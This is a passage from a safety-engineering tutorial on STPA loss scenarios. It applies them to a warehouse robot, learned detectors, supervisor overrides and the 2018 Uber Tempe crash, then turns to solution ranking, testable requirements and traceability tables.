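*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) looks for causes in the development process by applying STPA to every stage of building a highway driving system, from designing the training scenes to deployment. It treats development decisions as control actions. For example, omitting weaving traffic where ramps join a highway from the training scenes is an unsafe control action. For a perception module that misses small objects on the road, the paper lists three causes: too few examples in the training data, poor labelling of small objects, and a network design that is weak at detecting small moving targets.

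As written, these are a list of separate factors, which Leveson and Thomas warn against. By adding invented but checkable details, an analyst could turn the second into a scenario that shows which images to relabel. In this scenario, the people labelling the images overlook strips of tyre that cover only a few pixels, so the trained network outputs no object when a strip lies in the lane ahead. The planning software then registers the lane as clear, and the car brakes too late.

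Kou and colleagues say that a traditional STPA that looked only at operation would miss most of their development-stage findings. They did not run one for comparison, and STPA already allows people and organisations to be controllers. For example, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software with machine-learning parts, counts human oversight as a controller. Kou and colleagues' list of stages is still a useful prompt, because a diagram of only the finished vehicle has no place to show a labelling mistake.

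### Triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A triggering condition is a circumstance that sets off hazardous behaviour by exposing a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the system's performance or specification.

In LS-5, the kneeling worker is the triggering condition and the unstable labelling is an insufficiency of performance. If nobody had decided whether someone riding on a pallet truck counts as a person or as part of the load, that would be an insufficiency of specification. More training images would not help until someone decided, because the people labelling them would not know which label to use.

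The standard also sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The usual approach starts from a list of driving scenarios, and the unknown hazards are the dangerous scenarios missing from it. In *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, Yang, Di and colleagues propose instead using STPA to derive scenarios from the interaction between the controllers and the surroundings, which they say makes a complete set "no longer theoretically impossible".

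Their results do not test that claim. They report 13 hazards and a partial list of unsafe control actions for a highway pilot, and leave loss scenarios for later work. Some of the contexts they list are as broad as "unplanned situations while driving". A triggering condition for a learned detector is much narrower, and deriving one from a control diagram is the hard part.

### Searching for conditions by simulation

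Simulation can help find conditions that nobody has thought of. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Innes, Ireland and colleagues, 2023) starts from the assumptions a design depends on. Its example is a car that locks its doors when moving and unlocks them when stationary. The lock controller relies on pulses from the wheels, so the design assumes that the car is moving if and only if its wheels are turning.

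In one proof-of-concept method, analysts write the safety rule and its assumptions as logical statements, check that the rule follows from them, and then deny one assumption at a time. The example denies the assumption that a moving car's wheels are turning. If the wheels stop turning in a skid, the controller receives no pulses, its process model shows "not moving", and it unlocks the doors while the car is moving. Analysts can then use a driving simulator to search for physical conditions, such as low tyre friction, that make the assumption false. The example contains no learned component, but an analyst could also test the assumption that "the detector reports a person if and only if one is there". A simulated image may not confuse the detector as a real one would, however.

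Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, rely on experiments because the controller is a trained network. They trained a simulated delivery drone by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The trained program, called a policy, turns sensor readings directly into flight commands. They divide the mission into phases, such as avoiding obstacles and landing, and test each separately. In these tests, they vary the conditions step by step, delaying sensor data by up to five frames, blocking up to half of the field of view, and adding winds of up to 40 mph.

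These tests address the common problem that trained systems meet conditions in use that differ from those in training. They can show that a particular wind is associated with a particular unsafe action. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully interpret the network's decisions and that the method gives no formal guarantee. The search also covers only the disturbances that someone chose to vary.

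A policy of this kind may have no stored value that an analyst could call a belief. The analyst can still fill in the belief in the scenario by describing the situation in which the action would have been right. For example, the analyst can write that the drone descended as if the air were still.

### Leaving the operational design domain unnoticed

An automated system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate. Yang and colleagues use a US government scheme with six headings: physical infrastructure, operational constraints such as speed limits, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. For each limit under these headings, an analyst can ask how the controller would find out that the system had crossed it.

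**LS-6 (feedback):** The robot's ODD covers aisles under warehouse lighting. Someone opens a loading door at the end of an aisle, and low sun shines into the camera. The robot's light sensor faces the ceiling and gives a normal reading, so the robot continues at 2.0 m/s. The detector labels a person in the glare as goods until the robot is 1.4 m away, and the process model reads "field clear". The safety controller gives the Stop command 0.6 s after the person enters the field [UCA-1], and the robot reaches the person [H-1].

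Engineers could correct either of the two false beliefs here, that the field is clear and that the robot is within its ODD. The wet floor in LS-4 raises a similar problem. Writing "dry floors only" into the ODD would not make the robot stop any faster on a wet floor, so the scenario would remain open unless something detected the water or someone kept the robot away from it.

If a person has to take over when a car leaves its ODD, the car must both detect the exit and prompt the driver. Kou and colleagues give four reasons why this prompt might fail. The monitor may respond poorly to sudden changes, the message may reach the display too late, the threshold for asking may be wrong, or the car may send a prompt that is too easy to miss at high speed. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a framework that monitors weather, road conditions and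 vehicle behaviour for ODD violations, but the framework doesn't address whether the driver notices the prompt.

### A supervisor with an out-of-date picture

A person who can take over is a second controller of the same machine, with a separate process model. That model becomes outdated if the person looks away or receives old information.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a remote supervisor who can free it when it stops for a harmless object. An Override command lets the robot move for five seconds without checking the protective field. The hazard analysis then needs to include a new unsafe control action for this command.

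**UCA-2:** The supervisor gives the Override command when a person is in the protective field [H-1].

**LS-7 (feedback):** The robot has stopped for a carton, and its video reaches the supervisor 1.5 s late. A person walking towards the robot at 1.0 m/s appears to be 1.0 m outside the field but is already 0.5 m inside it. The supervisor believes the field is clear of people and gives the Override command [UCA-2]. The robot moves off towards the person [H-1].

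The video is accurate and the supervisor is paying attention, but the video arrives late. Recording the cause only as "operator error" would lead to more training for the supervisor, which would not reduce the delay.

Another danger in handing over control is that each controller acts as if the other is in charge. Baumgart and Punnekkat's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* analyses driverless haulers at a quarry. Fleet-control software normally directs the haulers, but an operator can ask to drive one by remote control. The software then sends the hauler an "Approve Checkout" message, which switches it to remote control. If a software fault or transmission error produces that message when no operator has asked for control, the hauler may keep moving with no controller connected.

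Baumgart and Punnekkat found 15 UCAs in this simplified case, but they argue that STPA misses dangers that involve several commands or mismatched states, because it examines one control action at a time. That seems too strong, since an analyst can include another controller's state in the context of a UCA. But STPA's diagram does not show those states, so the analyst has to remember to include them. A simple check is to list which controller each one treats as in charge at every step of a handover, and look for steps where they differ.

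### The Tempe crash as four loss scenarios

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was controlling the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

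The SUV was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact, and it hit her at 39 mph. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and investigators found no contributing mechanical defect. The hazard was the same as the robot's H-1, a moving vehicle too close to a person to stop in time.

The table separates what the NTSB reported from what an analyst has to infer to complete each scenario. Times are in seconds before impact.

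| Row and unsafe control action | Reported by the NTSB | Inferred by the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| **T-1, changing classifications:** the driving system does not brake while the woman is crossing towards the SUV's lane | The system labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", but never a pedestrian. Each change of label discarded her earlier positions. Until 1.5 s, it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. | With a steady track of her movement, the system would have predicted her path and braked in time. |
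| **T-2, designed delay:** the driving system withholds emergency braking when a collision is imminent | The system recognised the emergency at 1.2 s and suppressed braking for 1 s. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because the braking it was allowed to use could not prevent the crash. | The process model was now right about the danger, so the cause lay in the decision rule. |
| **T-3, disabled braking:** the Volvo's own safety system does not brake for the woman | Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. | The Volvo system would have performed about as well on the road. The simulations assumed ideal sensors. |
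| **T-4, inattentive operator:** the operator does not brake or steer in time | Her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down from about 6 s until about 1 s and began to steer at 0.02 s. | She still believed that the road was clear, or that the system would deal with anything on it. |

In T-1, the triggering condition was a person crossing with a bicycle away from a crosswalk. The unstable labels were an insufficiency of performance, but the system also had an insufficiency of specification. It assigned likely goals to the objects it recognised, and its designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk as a goal for pedestrians. It could predict such a crossing only from the movement of someone it had consistently labelled as a pedestrian. An analyst could have found this triggering condition with ordinary foresight, since Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000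 times and the company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers.

An easily overlooked cause in T-2 is the limit of 5 m/s³ that Uber's engineers had set on how quickly braking could build up, in addition to the delay they introduced because they were worried about false alarms. A rough calculation from the NTSB's recorded speeds suggests that braking at once under that limit would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, and the same maximum braking of 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph. A scenario that mentioned only the delay could lead engineers to remove it without reducing the impact speed much.

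The engineers also had a reason for T-3. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. Switching off Volvo's system avoided a conflict between controllers, but the NTSB found that Uber had not replaced all of its functions.

The rows also depend on one another. During the one-second delay in T-2, the driving system was waiting for the danger to prove false or for the operator to act, but it did not alert her until 0.2 s before impact. The main safeguard against T-2 was therefore the operator, whose lapse is T-4. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB could establish where she was looking but not what she believed. She told investigators that she had been using the vehicle's tablet, but the tablet's data did not support this.

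The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. An analyst can follow T-4 up to the managers as controllers without ranking the rows in this way. Uber had cut the number of operators per vehicle from two to one about five months before the crash. Its vehicles had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The reviews they did carry out caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018, so the managers had feedback that operators were not always watching the road.

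## From causes to recommended solutions

A loss scenario gives engineers something specific to prevent. In the procedure Thomas teaches, a team looks for solutions twice, first for the four broad scenarios for an unsafe control action (UCA) and then for the detailed causes behind them. Each proposal is a recommended solution and becomes a mitigation only once the team has adopted and implemented it.

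### Alternating between scenarios and solutions

Thomas demonstrates this on the Mars Polar Lander. In the broad class 1 scenario, the controller disables the thrusters despite a correct signal that the lander is still in the air. One solution is a mechanical interlock that prevents the thrusters from shutting down before the lander touches the ground. Another is a software rule against shutting them down without an active landing signal. An engineer can propose either solution without knowing why the controller might disable the thrusters.

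The team then looks for reasons, such as a controller that ignores its touchdown input after any fault during the descent. These reasons lead to narrower proposals. The controller could have a way to clear the fault, rely on agreement between two of the three touchdown sensors instead of ignoring all of them, or use the radar altimeter, which measures height, as a backup.

In the class 2 scenario, the touchdown signal is wrong. The altimeter could help here too, or the software could filter out touchdown signals shorter than some number of milliseconds. Once the team knows that the unfolding legs can cause the false signal, it could also have the controller ignore the touchdown sensors until a set point in the descent, or choose a sensor that does not rely on vibration.

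Thomas writes most of these proposals as questions and leaves the filter's duration "TBD". The filter would have to outlast the vibration from the legs, but it would also delay the response to a real landing. Leveson and Thomas point out that the engines must shut down immediately on landing to avoid damaging the craft, so there may be no duration that meets both needs. The robot's dust filter has the same tradeoff, since a longer wait prevents more false stops but delays real ones.

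### Changing the structure or the behaviour

Thomas divides solutions into structural changes, which add or remove a part of the control structure, and behavioural changes, which specify what a part must do and when. The table applies his prompts to the robot.

| Kind of change | Prompt | Possible solution for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Add or remove a controller | Add a second safety controller that can also stop the robot (LS-1) |
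| Structural | Add or remove a command | Remove the supervisor's Override command (LS-7) |
| Structural | Add or remove feedback | Add a scanner that can see past an overhanging load (LS-2) |
| Structural | Add or remove a process | Stop using robots in aisles where people work (all scenarios) |
| Behavioural | What must the controller do, and when? | Keep to a lower speed in shared aisles (LS-1 to LS-4) |
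| Behavioural | What must the feedback do, and when? | Deliver video to the supervisor within 0.2 s (LS-7) |
| Behavioural | What must the process model include? | Include whether the floor is wet (LS-4) |
| Behavioural | What must the process do? | Brake at 2.0 m/s² even on a wet floor (LS-4) |

The solution does not have to be in the part of the loop where the problem arises. The overhanging load in LS-2, for example, causes a feedback problem. A second scanner would improve the feedback, but a frame at the loading station that blocks oversized loads would also prevent the scenario, and it needs no software.

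Teams looking for hazards tend to think of things to add, so they can easily neglect the prompts about removing things. Thomas notes that choosing solutions to fit specific scenarios can help avoid unnecessary complexity in a design.

### Why it helps to solve problems early

A solution to a broad scenario can block many detailed causes. The lander's mechanical interlock would keep the engines running whether the false command came from vibrating legs, the parachute opening or a badly designed fault mode. It would also block causes that nobody had thought of. A rule to ignore the sensors while the legs unfold would block only one of these causes. The team would still have to analyse the interlock, including what would happen if it jammed after landing.

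Early changes are also cheaper. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 report by Frola and Miller, who claimed that engineers make 70 to 90% of safety-related design decisions during concept development. That figure is old and comes from aircraft acquisition, so it may not apply to a warehouse robot. Even so, engineers can change the length of a protective field on a drawing in minutes, whereas once the company has bought 50 robots, a longer field could mean replacing every scanner.

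According to Leveson and Thomas, a team that finds a flaw late tends to look first for arguments that the flaw does not need fixing. If those fail, the team adds redundancy or expects operators to notice and correct the problem, and neither works very well.

A team that chooses a solution early, before it knows the details, can still miss something. For instance, a lower speed would help if the controller gave the Stop command late, but not if it never gave the command. The team therefore still needs the detailed scenarios, even after it has accepted a solution to the broad one.

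### Eliminate, control, warn, train

Engineers often have several possible solutions to one scenario. The US Department of Defense's system-safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, sets an order of precedence for choosing among them. Engineers first try to eliminate the hazard. If they cannot, they reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. The standard lists approaches for doing this, in order of decreasing effectiveness according to AcqNotes' *System Safety*.

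The table applies the order to LS-7, in which the supervisor's video arrives 1.5 s late and the supervisor overrides the robot's stop while a person is in the field.

| Order of precedence | Possible solution for LS-7 |
|---|---|
| 1. Eliminate the hazard by choice of design | Remove the Override command |
| 2. Reduce the risk by altering the design | Limit the robot to 0.3 m/s during an override |
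| 3. Add engineered safety features or devices | Block the command if the scanner has detected movement in the field in the last 2 s |
| 4. Add warning devices | Sound a horn for 2 s before the robot moves |
| 5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Train supervisors to wait 2 s and check the video again |

The solutions lower in the table depend more on people. The horn works only if the person hears it and moves, and the training works only if the supervisor remembers it on a busy shift. The third solution covers the period that the supervisor cannot yet see, but it does not protect someone who walks up after the robot starts moving. A team could combine it with the lower speed.

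The first solution may not be the best. It would eliminate UCA-2, the unsafe override, but not H-1, because the robot would still share the aisle with people. A worker would also have to walk up to the stopped robot and clear away the carton, which could put more people in front of robots than before. A team can use the order to decide which kind of solution to consider first, but they still have to compare the effects of each solution.

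A problem that looks like human error may have a better solution than training. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight downward pitch that pilots feel when an aircraft comes to a stop, so they kept pressing the brakes longer and harder than necessary. The owners could have trained the pilots to be gentler or bought stronger pedals, but Leveson and Thomas recommend changing the software so that pilots feel the pitch.

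Training and operating procedures can still help. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) makes recommendations for operation and operator training as well as for design. Often, though, a physical control is available for the same problem. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), written at the Finnish research centre VTT, considers an industrial site where an autonomous machine locates people by the electronic tags they wear. People could be reminded to wear their tags, or a gate could admit only people with tags, which would work even if someone forgot the reminder.

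In Nathaniel Peper's 2017 analysis of an aircraft factory, which Leveson and Thomas reproduce, a team weighs such options for real equipment. Large automated vehicles carried aircraft parts, and only safety scanners and the alertness of people nearby kept the vehicles from hitting anyone. Workers elsewhere in the company had already bypassed scanners whose malfunctions put them behind schedule. If a worker left a vehicle's scanners off, the next operator would have no indication of it.

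The team proposed lights or a tone to warn everyone nearby when the scanners were off. It also considered having the drive motors detect resistance, so that a vehicle would stop when it pushed against something. This could make a collision less severe and would not depend on the scanners, but it would not keep the vehicle at a safe distance. An interlock that prevented driving with the scanners off would rank above the warning lights, but it could leave a vehicle with a faulty scanner stranded in the middle of the factory. Letting such a vehicle move only very slowly might be a workable compromise.

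### Ranking the scenarios

A large analysis can produce hundreds or even thousands of scenarios, and a team has to decide where to start. Berger presents a scoring method that uses risk priority numbers (RPNs). The team first scores each UCA and then each of its scenarios:

RPN of a UCA = severity × available time to respond × knowledge of the UCA

RPN of a scenario = RPN of its UCA × likelihood × knowledge of the scenario

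Each factor runs from 1 to 5. A high number means severe harm, little time to respond or frequent occurrence. For the two knowledge factors, it means the analysts know little. A UCA can therefore score up to 125 and a scenario up to 3,125. The team can drop low-scoring UCAs before writing any scenarios for them, then use the scenario scores to decide which scenarios to solve first.

Leveson and Thomas object to estimating likelihood. They argue that nobody can know how likely a hazardous condition is before the detailed design exists, or even afterwards if the system relies heavily on software. Past data does not help when a new system differs much from older ones, and people are poor at estimating how often unusual events occur. On real projects, Leveson and Thomas have seen teams dismiss hazards as "marginal" or extremely unlikely even when those hazards had reasonable causal scenarios.

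This is a strong objection to the likelihood factor, but only the second formula includes that factor. Some likelihoods can also be measured. For example, a warehouse can record how many hours a month its floors are wet. But the dust filter waits four scans every time there is enough dust, so it makes little sense to ask how likely the software is to do this. The knowledge factors have the advantage of moving scenarios that the team does not understand up the list.

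Under the first formula, a team that drops a UCA also loses the class 3 and class 4 scenarios it would have written from the same templates. Dropping UCA-1, for example, would remove the network delay and the wet floor from the analysis, even though both can cause a collision when the controller gives its command on time.

Multiplying scores can also give combinations of causes too low a priority. Suppose a team gives UCA-1 a 5 for severity, 5 for available time and 2 for knowledge, which multiply to 50. The wet floor is common, so it gets 4 for likelihood and 2 for knowledge, which brings the product to 400. Dust is less common but well understood, so it gets 2 and 1, for a product of 100. Dust and a wet floor together are rare and get 1 and 2, which also gives 100. The team would leave the combination until late, although solutions that work for either condition alone can fail when both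 are present.

In Berger's experience, scoring shifted the work towards estimating the factors instead of reducing it, and the team needed system experts to be closely involved to make cuts in the right places. She found scoring more useful for deciding which results should influence the design. A team may also have no choice about scoring, since under MIL-STD-882E engineers assess the probability as well as the severity of mishaps, according to AcqNotes. A sensible compromise is to use the scores to decide what to work on first, but not to close a scenario just because its score is low.

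### The robot's options

A team has to test solutions against more than one scenario. For example, the robot must stop within its 2.0 m protective field in both LS-1 (the dust filter) and LS-4 (the wet floor, where it brakes at only 1.2 m/s²).

The obvious solution to LS-1 is to have the filter wait for one extra scan instead of four. Another option is to leave the filter alone and slow the robot from 2.0 to 1.5 m/s. The table gives the stopping distances in dusty air, calculated with the same formula as before.

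| Change | Reaction time | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 s | 2.40 m | 3.07 m |
| One extra scan | 0.4 s | 1.80 m | 2.47 m |
| Speed of 1.5 m/s | 0.7 s | 1.61 m | 1.99 m |
| Both | 0.4 s | 1.16 m | 1.54 m |

The shorter filter prevents LS-1 as written, with 0.2 m to spare, but on a wet floor the robot would still hit the person. Slowing down avoids the collision on both floors, but on the wet one it leaves a margin of only about 1 cm, which another 0.01 s of delay would use up. With both changes, the robot has 0.46 m to spare in dust and on a wet floor. Reducing speed has the greater effect because it shortens both the distance travelled during any delay and the braking distance, which rises with the square of speed.

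Two solutions can also each work for their own scenario and fail together. Suppose one engineer solves LS-1 with the shorter filter and another solves LS-4 by reducing the speed to 1.8 m/s. In clean air, the slower robot stops on a wet floor in 1.89 m, so both engineers can show that their solution works. If the air is dusty and the floor is wet, the robot needs 2.07 m:

*d* = 1.8 × 0.4 + 1.8² / (2 × 1.2) = 0.72 + 1.35 = 2.07 m

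Both engineers' arithmetic is correct, but the second assumed clean air because LS-4 does not mention dust. A team can catch this by listing the conditions that lengthen the reaction time and those that weaken the braking, then calculating the worst plausible combination.

The two changes leave some problems unsolved. In LS-6, glare hides a person from the detector until the robot is 1.4 m away. At 1.5 m/s, in clean air and on a dry floor, the robot can stop in 1.01 m, so it would avoid the collision. But stronger glare might hide the person until the robot was 0.9 m away, too close to stop in time. The lower speed makes LS-6 less dangerous but does not correct the detector, and the same is true of the overhanging load in LS-2.

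The calculations also still assume that people do not move. Even with both changes, the robot would need a field of about 3.2 m to stop in time in dust and on a wet floor if someone walked towards it at 1.0 m/s. A field that long would cause more stops in narrow aisles, so the team would have to analyse it as a separate solution.

### Requirements with a number and a test

A solution such as "make the filter faster" does not tell an engineer when the work is finished. The team needs to turn it into a requirement that someone can test. Assume that it adopts both changes and also limits the network delay in LS-3:

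- **RS-1:** The dust filter must add no more than 0.1 s to the safety controller's reaction time [LS-1].
- **RS-2:** The robot must not exceed 1.5 m/s in aisles where people work [LS-1, LS-4].
- **RS-3:** The brakes must receive the Stop command within 0.2 s of the safety controller sending it [LS-3].

To test RS-1, engineers can blow dust in front of the scanner, move a dummy into the field 200 times and check that the controller gives every Stop command within 0.4 s. For RS-3, they can load the network with its heaviest expected traffic. They should then test with dust, a busy network and a wet floor all at once. The formula predicts that the robot will stop within 1.84 m. A longer distance would show that an assumption is wrong, such as that the brakes act instantly.

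A new solution can also change the basis of an older requirement. The 0.5 s deadline in constraint C-1 was calculated for a robot moving at 2.0 m/s on a dry floor. At 1.5 m/s on a wet floor, the robot needs 0.94 m of the field to brake and crosses the remaining 1.06 m in 0.71 s. If the network is allowed 0.2 s of that, the controller has about 0.5 s left. C-1 can stay as it is, but the team has to record the new reasoning.

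Several example requirements in Berger's guide would be difficult to test. One is that a tag must work at all times, whatever the weather. An engineer could make this testable by specifying how far away the tag reader must detect a tag, in how much rain and within what time. Another requirement is that a remote operator "must receive proper training". Berger explains that the system is imaginary, her team did not include technical experts, and the requirements are a starting point.

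A number in a requirement should describe something the team can measure. Leveson and Thomas quote an aviation requirement that an aircraft should lose all wheel braking on fewer than 5 in 10 million flights. They accept that such requirements may have been reasonable when brakes were almost entirely hardware with known failure rates, but argue that engineers cannot ensure an aircraft meets them when the braking system includes software. A deadline for a command is easier to check, although testing cannot prove that the software will always meet it.

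Testing is a separate step from making the change. *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012) describes an eight-element process in which engineers first reduce the risk and then verify, validate and document the reduction.

The design will not be able to handle some causes. At 1.5 m/s with a total delay of 0.6 s, the robot can stop in time only if the floor allows braking of at least about 1.02 m/s², which spilled oil might prevent. Leveson and Thomas say that developers must pass scenarios like this to the system's operators, who can add their own controls. The warehouse could close an aisle after a spill until someone has cleaned and checked it. A general warning to take care on slippery floors would leave each worker to decide what to do.

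### Analysing what the solutions add

Every solution changes the system, so the team has to analyse the new parts as well. Analysts leave safeguards out when they use STPA to look for unsafe control actions, but Berger points out that they can also use it to examine the safeguards.

Leveson and Thomas do this with an aircraft's brakes. The more detailed design adds a hydraulic controller with three valves, partly to address earlier scenarios. The controller introduces new unsafe control actions. If it opens one of the valves during a fault that requires the alternate brakes, the aircraft loses both normal and alternate braking. Its anti-skid function, which releases the brakes when the wheels turn too slowly, could also treat slow taxiing as a skid and release them.

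A safeguard against one hazard can cause another. The protection that keeps thrust reversers from deploying in flight contributed to the Moscow crash. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar landing on a very wet runway, where the wheels hydroplaned, the pilots could not activate the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end into a small hill.

With the shorter filter, more puffs of dust will stop the robot. Workers who keep losing time may start covering or disconnecting the scanner, much as workers bypassed scanners at Peper's company. The supervisor may also use the Override command more often, which gives LS-7 more chances to occur. The team could set a limit on false stops per shift and count them during a trial. If the robot exceeds the limit, the team may need a scanner that copes better with dust.

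The robot also needs a way to enforce the speed limit in RS-2. Suppose engineers add a wheel-speed sensor so that the safety controller can stop the robot if it exceeds 1.5 m/s. They then use the same sensor to release the Stop command once the robot is at rest, so that it can back away from the person. Using the sensor to release the command creates a new cause of an unsafe control action that the earlier design already had to avoid.

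**UCA-3:** The safety controller releases the Stop command before the robot has come to rest, with a person in the protective field [H-1].

**LS-8 (feedback):** The robot brakes on a wet floor to avoid a person, and its wheels lock. The sensor reports a wheel speed of zero while the robot is still sliding. The safety controller's process model changes to "at rest", so the controller releases the Stop command [UCA-3]. The wheels roll freely again and the robot reaches the person [H-1].

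The sensor is working correctly, since the wheels really have stopped. One solution is to have the controller hold the Stop command for at least 2 s. From 1.5 m/s on the wet floor, the robot needs 1.25 s to brake, plus up to 0.2 s for the command to reach the brakes. This solution requires no new sensor or command, and its main drawback is that the robot must wait a little longer before backing away.

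## Recording scenarios in a traceable table

The robot's team now has eight scenarios, three requirements and several proposals that nobody has accepted or rejected. A loss-scenario table keeps these together, so an engineer can look up what the team did about a cause or why a requirement exists. Real projects have much more to record. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 UCAs and 320 loss scenarios, counting one UCA of each type per action and one scenario of each class per UCA.

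### What each column is for

| Column | What the analyst records | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A short label, such as LS-1, that the team never reuses | Test reports have nothing fixed to refer to, and a reworded scenario can look like a new one |
| UCA and hazard links | The UCA behind the scenario and the hazard it leads to | When engineers change a command, they cannot find the scenarios to recheck |
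| Scenario sentence | The chain from a physical condition to the hazard | Only a list of factors remains, and readers have to guess how they combine |
| Causal factors | Each contributing condition, with its own identifier | Nobody can search for every scenario that involves a wet floor |
| Class | Controller, feedback, control path or controlled process | The team can overlook a whole part of the control loop |
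| Assumptions | Whatever has to be true for the reasoning to hold | A scenario stays closed after conditions have changed |
| Recommended solutions | Every serious proposal, including rejected ones | Someone proposes a rejected idea again two years later |
| Decision and reason | Whether the team adopted the proposal, rejected it or passed it on, and why | A rejected proposal looks the same as a forgotten one |
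| Requirement | The rule that designers must meet, with a number | Designers and testers have only a general intention to work from |
| Evidence | The test or analysis, its result and the version tested | An untested solution looks the same as one that works |
| Owner | One named person | Everyone expects someone else to finish the work |
| Status | Open or closed | Nobody can list the remaining work |

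The next table shows two completed records for the robot. The fields are listed down the page because 12 columns would not fit across it. The test results are invented.

| Column | Dust filter | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | LS-1 | LS-4 |
| UCA and hazard links | UCA-1, which leads to H-1 | Filed under UCA-1; leads directly to H-1 |
| Scenario sentence | In dusty air, the filter waits for four more scans. The controller gives the Stop command 0.7 s after a person enters the field, and the robot reaches the person. | The brakes receive the Stop command after 0.3 s, but on a wet floor the robot slows at only 1.2 m/s². It needs 2.27 m to stop and reaches the person. |
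| Causal factors | CF-1: dust; CF-2: four-scan filter; CF-3: speed of 2.0 m/s | CF-3; CF-4: wet floor |
| Class | Controller | Controlled process |
| Assumptions | A-1: the person stands still; A-2: the brakes act at once; A-3: the floor is dry | A-1; A-2; A-4: the floor allows braking of at least 1.2 m/s² |
| Recommended solutions | SOL-1: wait for one extra scan; SOL-2: limit speed to 1.5 m/s in shared aisles | SOL-2; SOL-3: close an aisle after a spill |
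| Decision and reason | Adopt both, because SOL-1 alone would not prevent a collision on a wet floor | Adopt SOL-2. Pass SOL-3 to the warehouse, because the robot cannot stop in time on spilled oil. |
| Requirement | RS-1, RS-2 | RS-2 |
| Evidence | EV-1: 200 dust tests, longest delay 0.38 s; EV-2: one-week speed log, top speed 1.47 m/s | EV-2; EV-3: stopping test with dust, a busy network and a wet floor, not yet run |
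| Owner | Control software engineer | Brake engineer |
| Status | Closed | Open |

LS-4 stays open although the speed log shows that the robot meets RS-2, its speed limit. Only the stopping test can show whether keeping to that limit lets the robot stop in time on a wet floor.

The assumptions matter most after the team has closed a scenario. Suppose a trial shows that people often walk towards the robot at 1.0 m/s. The 2.0 m field would then be too short in dusty air, even with both changes and a dry floor. The team could search the table for assumption A-1, find scenario LS-1, and would have to reopen it even though the robot had passed every test.

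LS-4 also shows why the links need labels. UCA-1 does not occur in LS-4, so an unlabelled link between them might lead a reader to look for a fault in the controller. Without any link, someone checking whether the team had covered all four classes for UCA-1 would not find LS-4.

### Why one flat sheet is not enough

LS-1 has two requirements, and RS-2 applies to both LS-1 and LS-4. Links in an STPA record are often many-to-many like this. The Eclipse Foundation's *RAFIA STPA glossary* notes, for example, that preventing one UCA may take several controller constraints, and one constraint may address several UCAs.

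A single spreadsheet handles such links badly. If each cell can hold only one item, LS-1 needs 12 rows to show every combination of its three causal factors, two requirements and two pieces of evidence, and some of those rows would wrongly pair the dust test with the speed limit. Putting several items in one cell avoids the extra rows but hides which test supports which requirement. The spreadsheet also repeats requirements that scenarios share, so if an engineer lowers the speed limit to 1.4 m/s in the row for LS-1 but forgets the row for LS-4, the record contains two speed limits.

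The usual remedy is to keep a separate table for each kind of item and record the links as pairs of identifiers:

- LS-1 → RS-1
- LS-1 → RS-2
- LS-4 → RS-2
- RS-1 → EV-1
- RS-2 → EV-2
- LS-4 → EV-3

The wording of RS-2 now exists in one place, and both scenarios refer to it. A small team can do this with several sheets in one workbook, but a larger team will probably want a database or a modelling tool.

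Identifiers should not carry information that may change. A label such as "LS-PATH-3" would become misleading if the team later decided that the brake valves belonged to the controlled process rather than the control path.

### Queries that find gaps

Once the links are in place, the team can search for missing ones. For example, to find UCAs with missing classes, it lists every combination of UCA and class and removes those that have a scenario. The robot's three UCAs and the four classes make 12 combinations. Six have at least one scenario, which leaves six without any.

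| Query | Result for the robot |
|---|---|
| Which UCAs have no scenario in some class? | UCA-2 and UCA-3 each have only a feedback scenario |
| Which scenarios have no decision? | LS-2, LS-5, LS-6, LS-7 and LS-8 |
| Which mitigations have no evidence? | RS-3: engineers have changed the network but have not tested it under load |
| Which requirements have no parent? | RS-4: the robot must sound a horn for 2 s before it moves |

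In the last case, someone added the horn after a meeting about LS-7 and forgot to link it. The requirement could instead have come from a danger that nobody had written down, or it could have had no purpose. If the requirement has no parent, a later engineer who finds the horn annoying can't tell whether removing it is safe.

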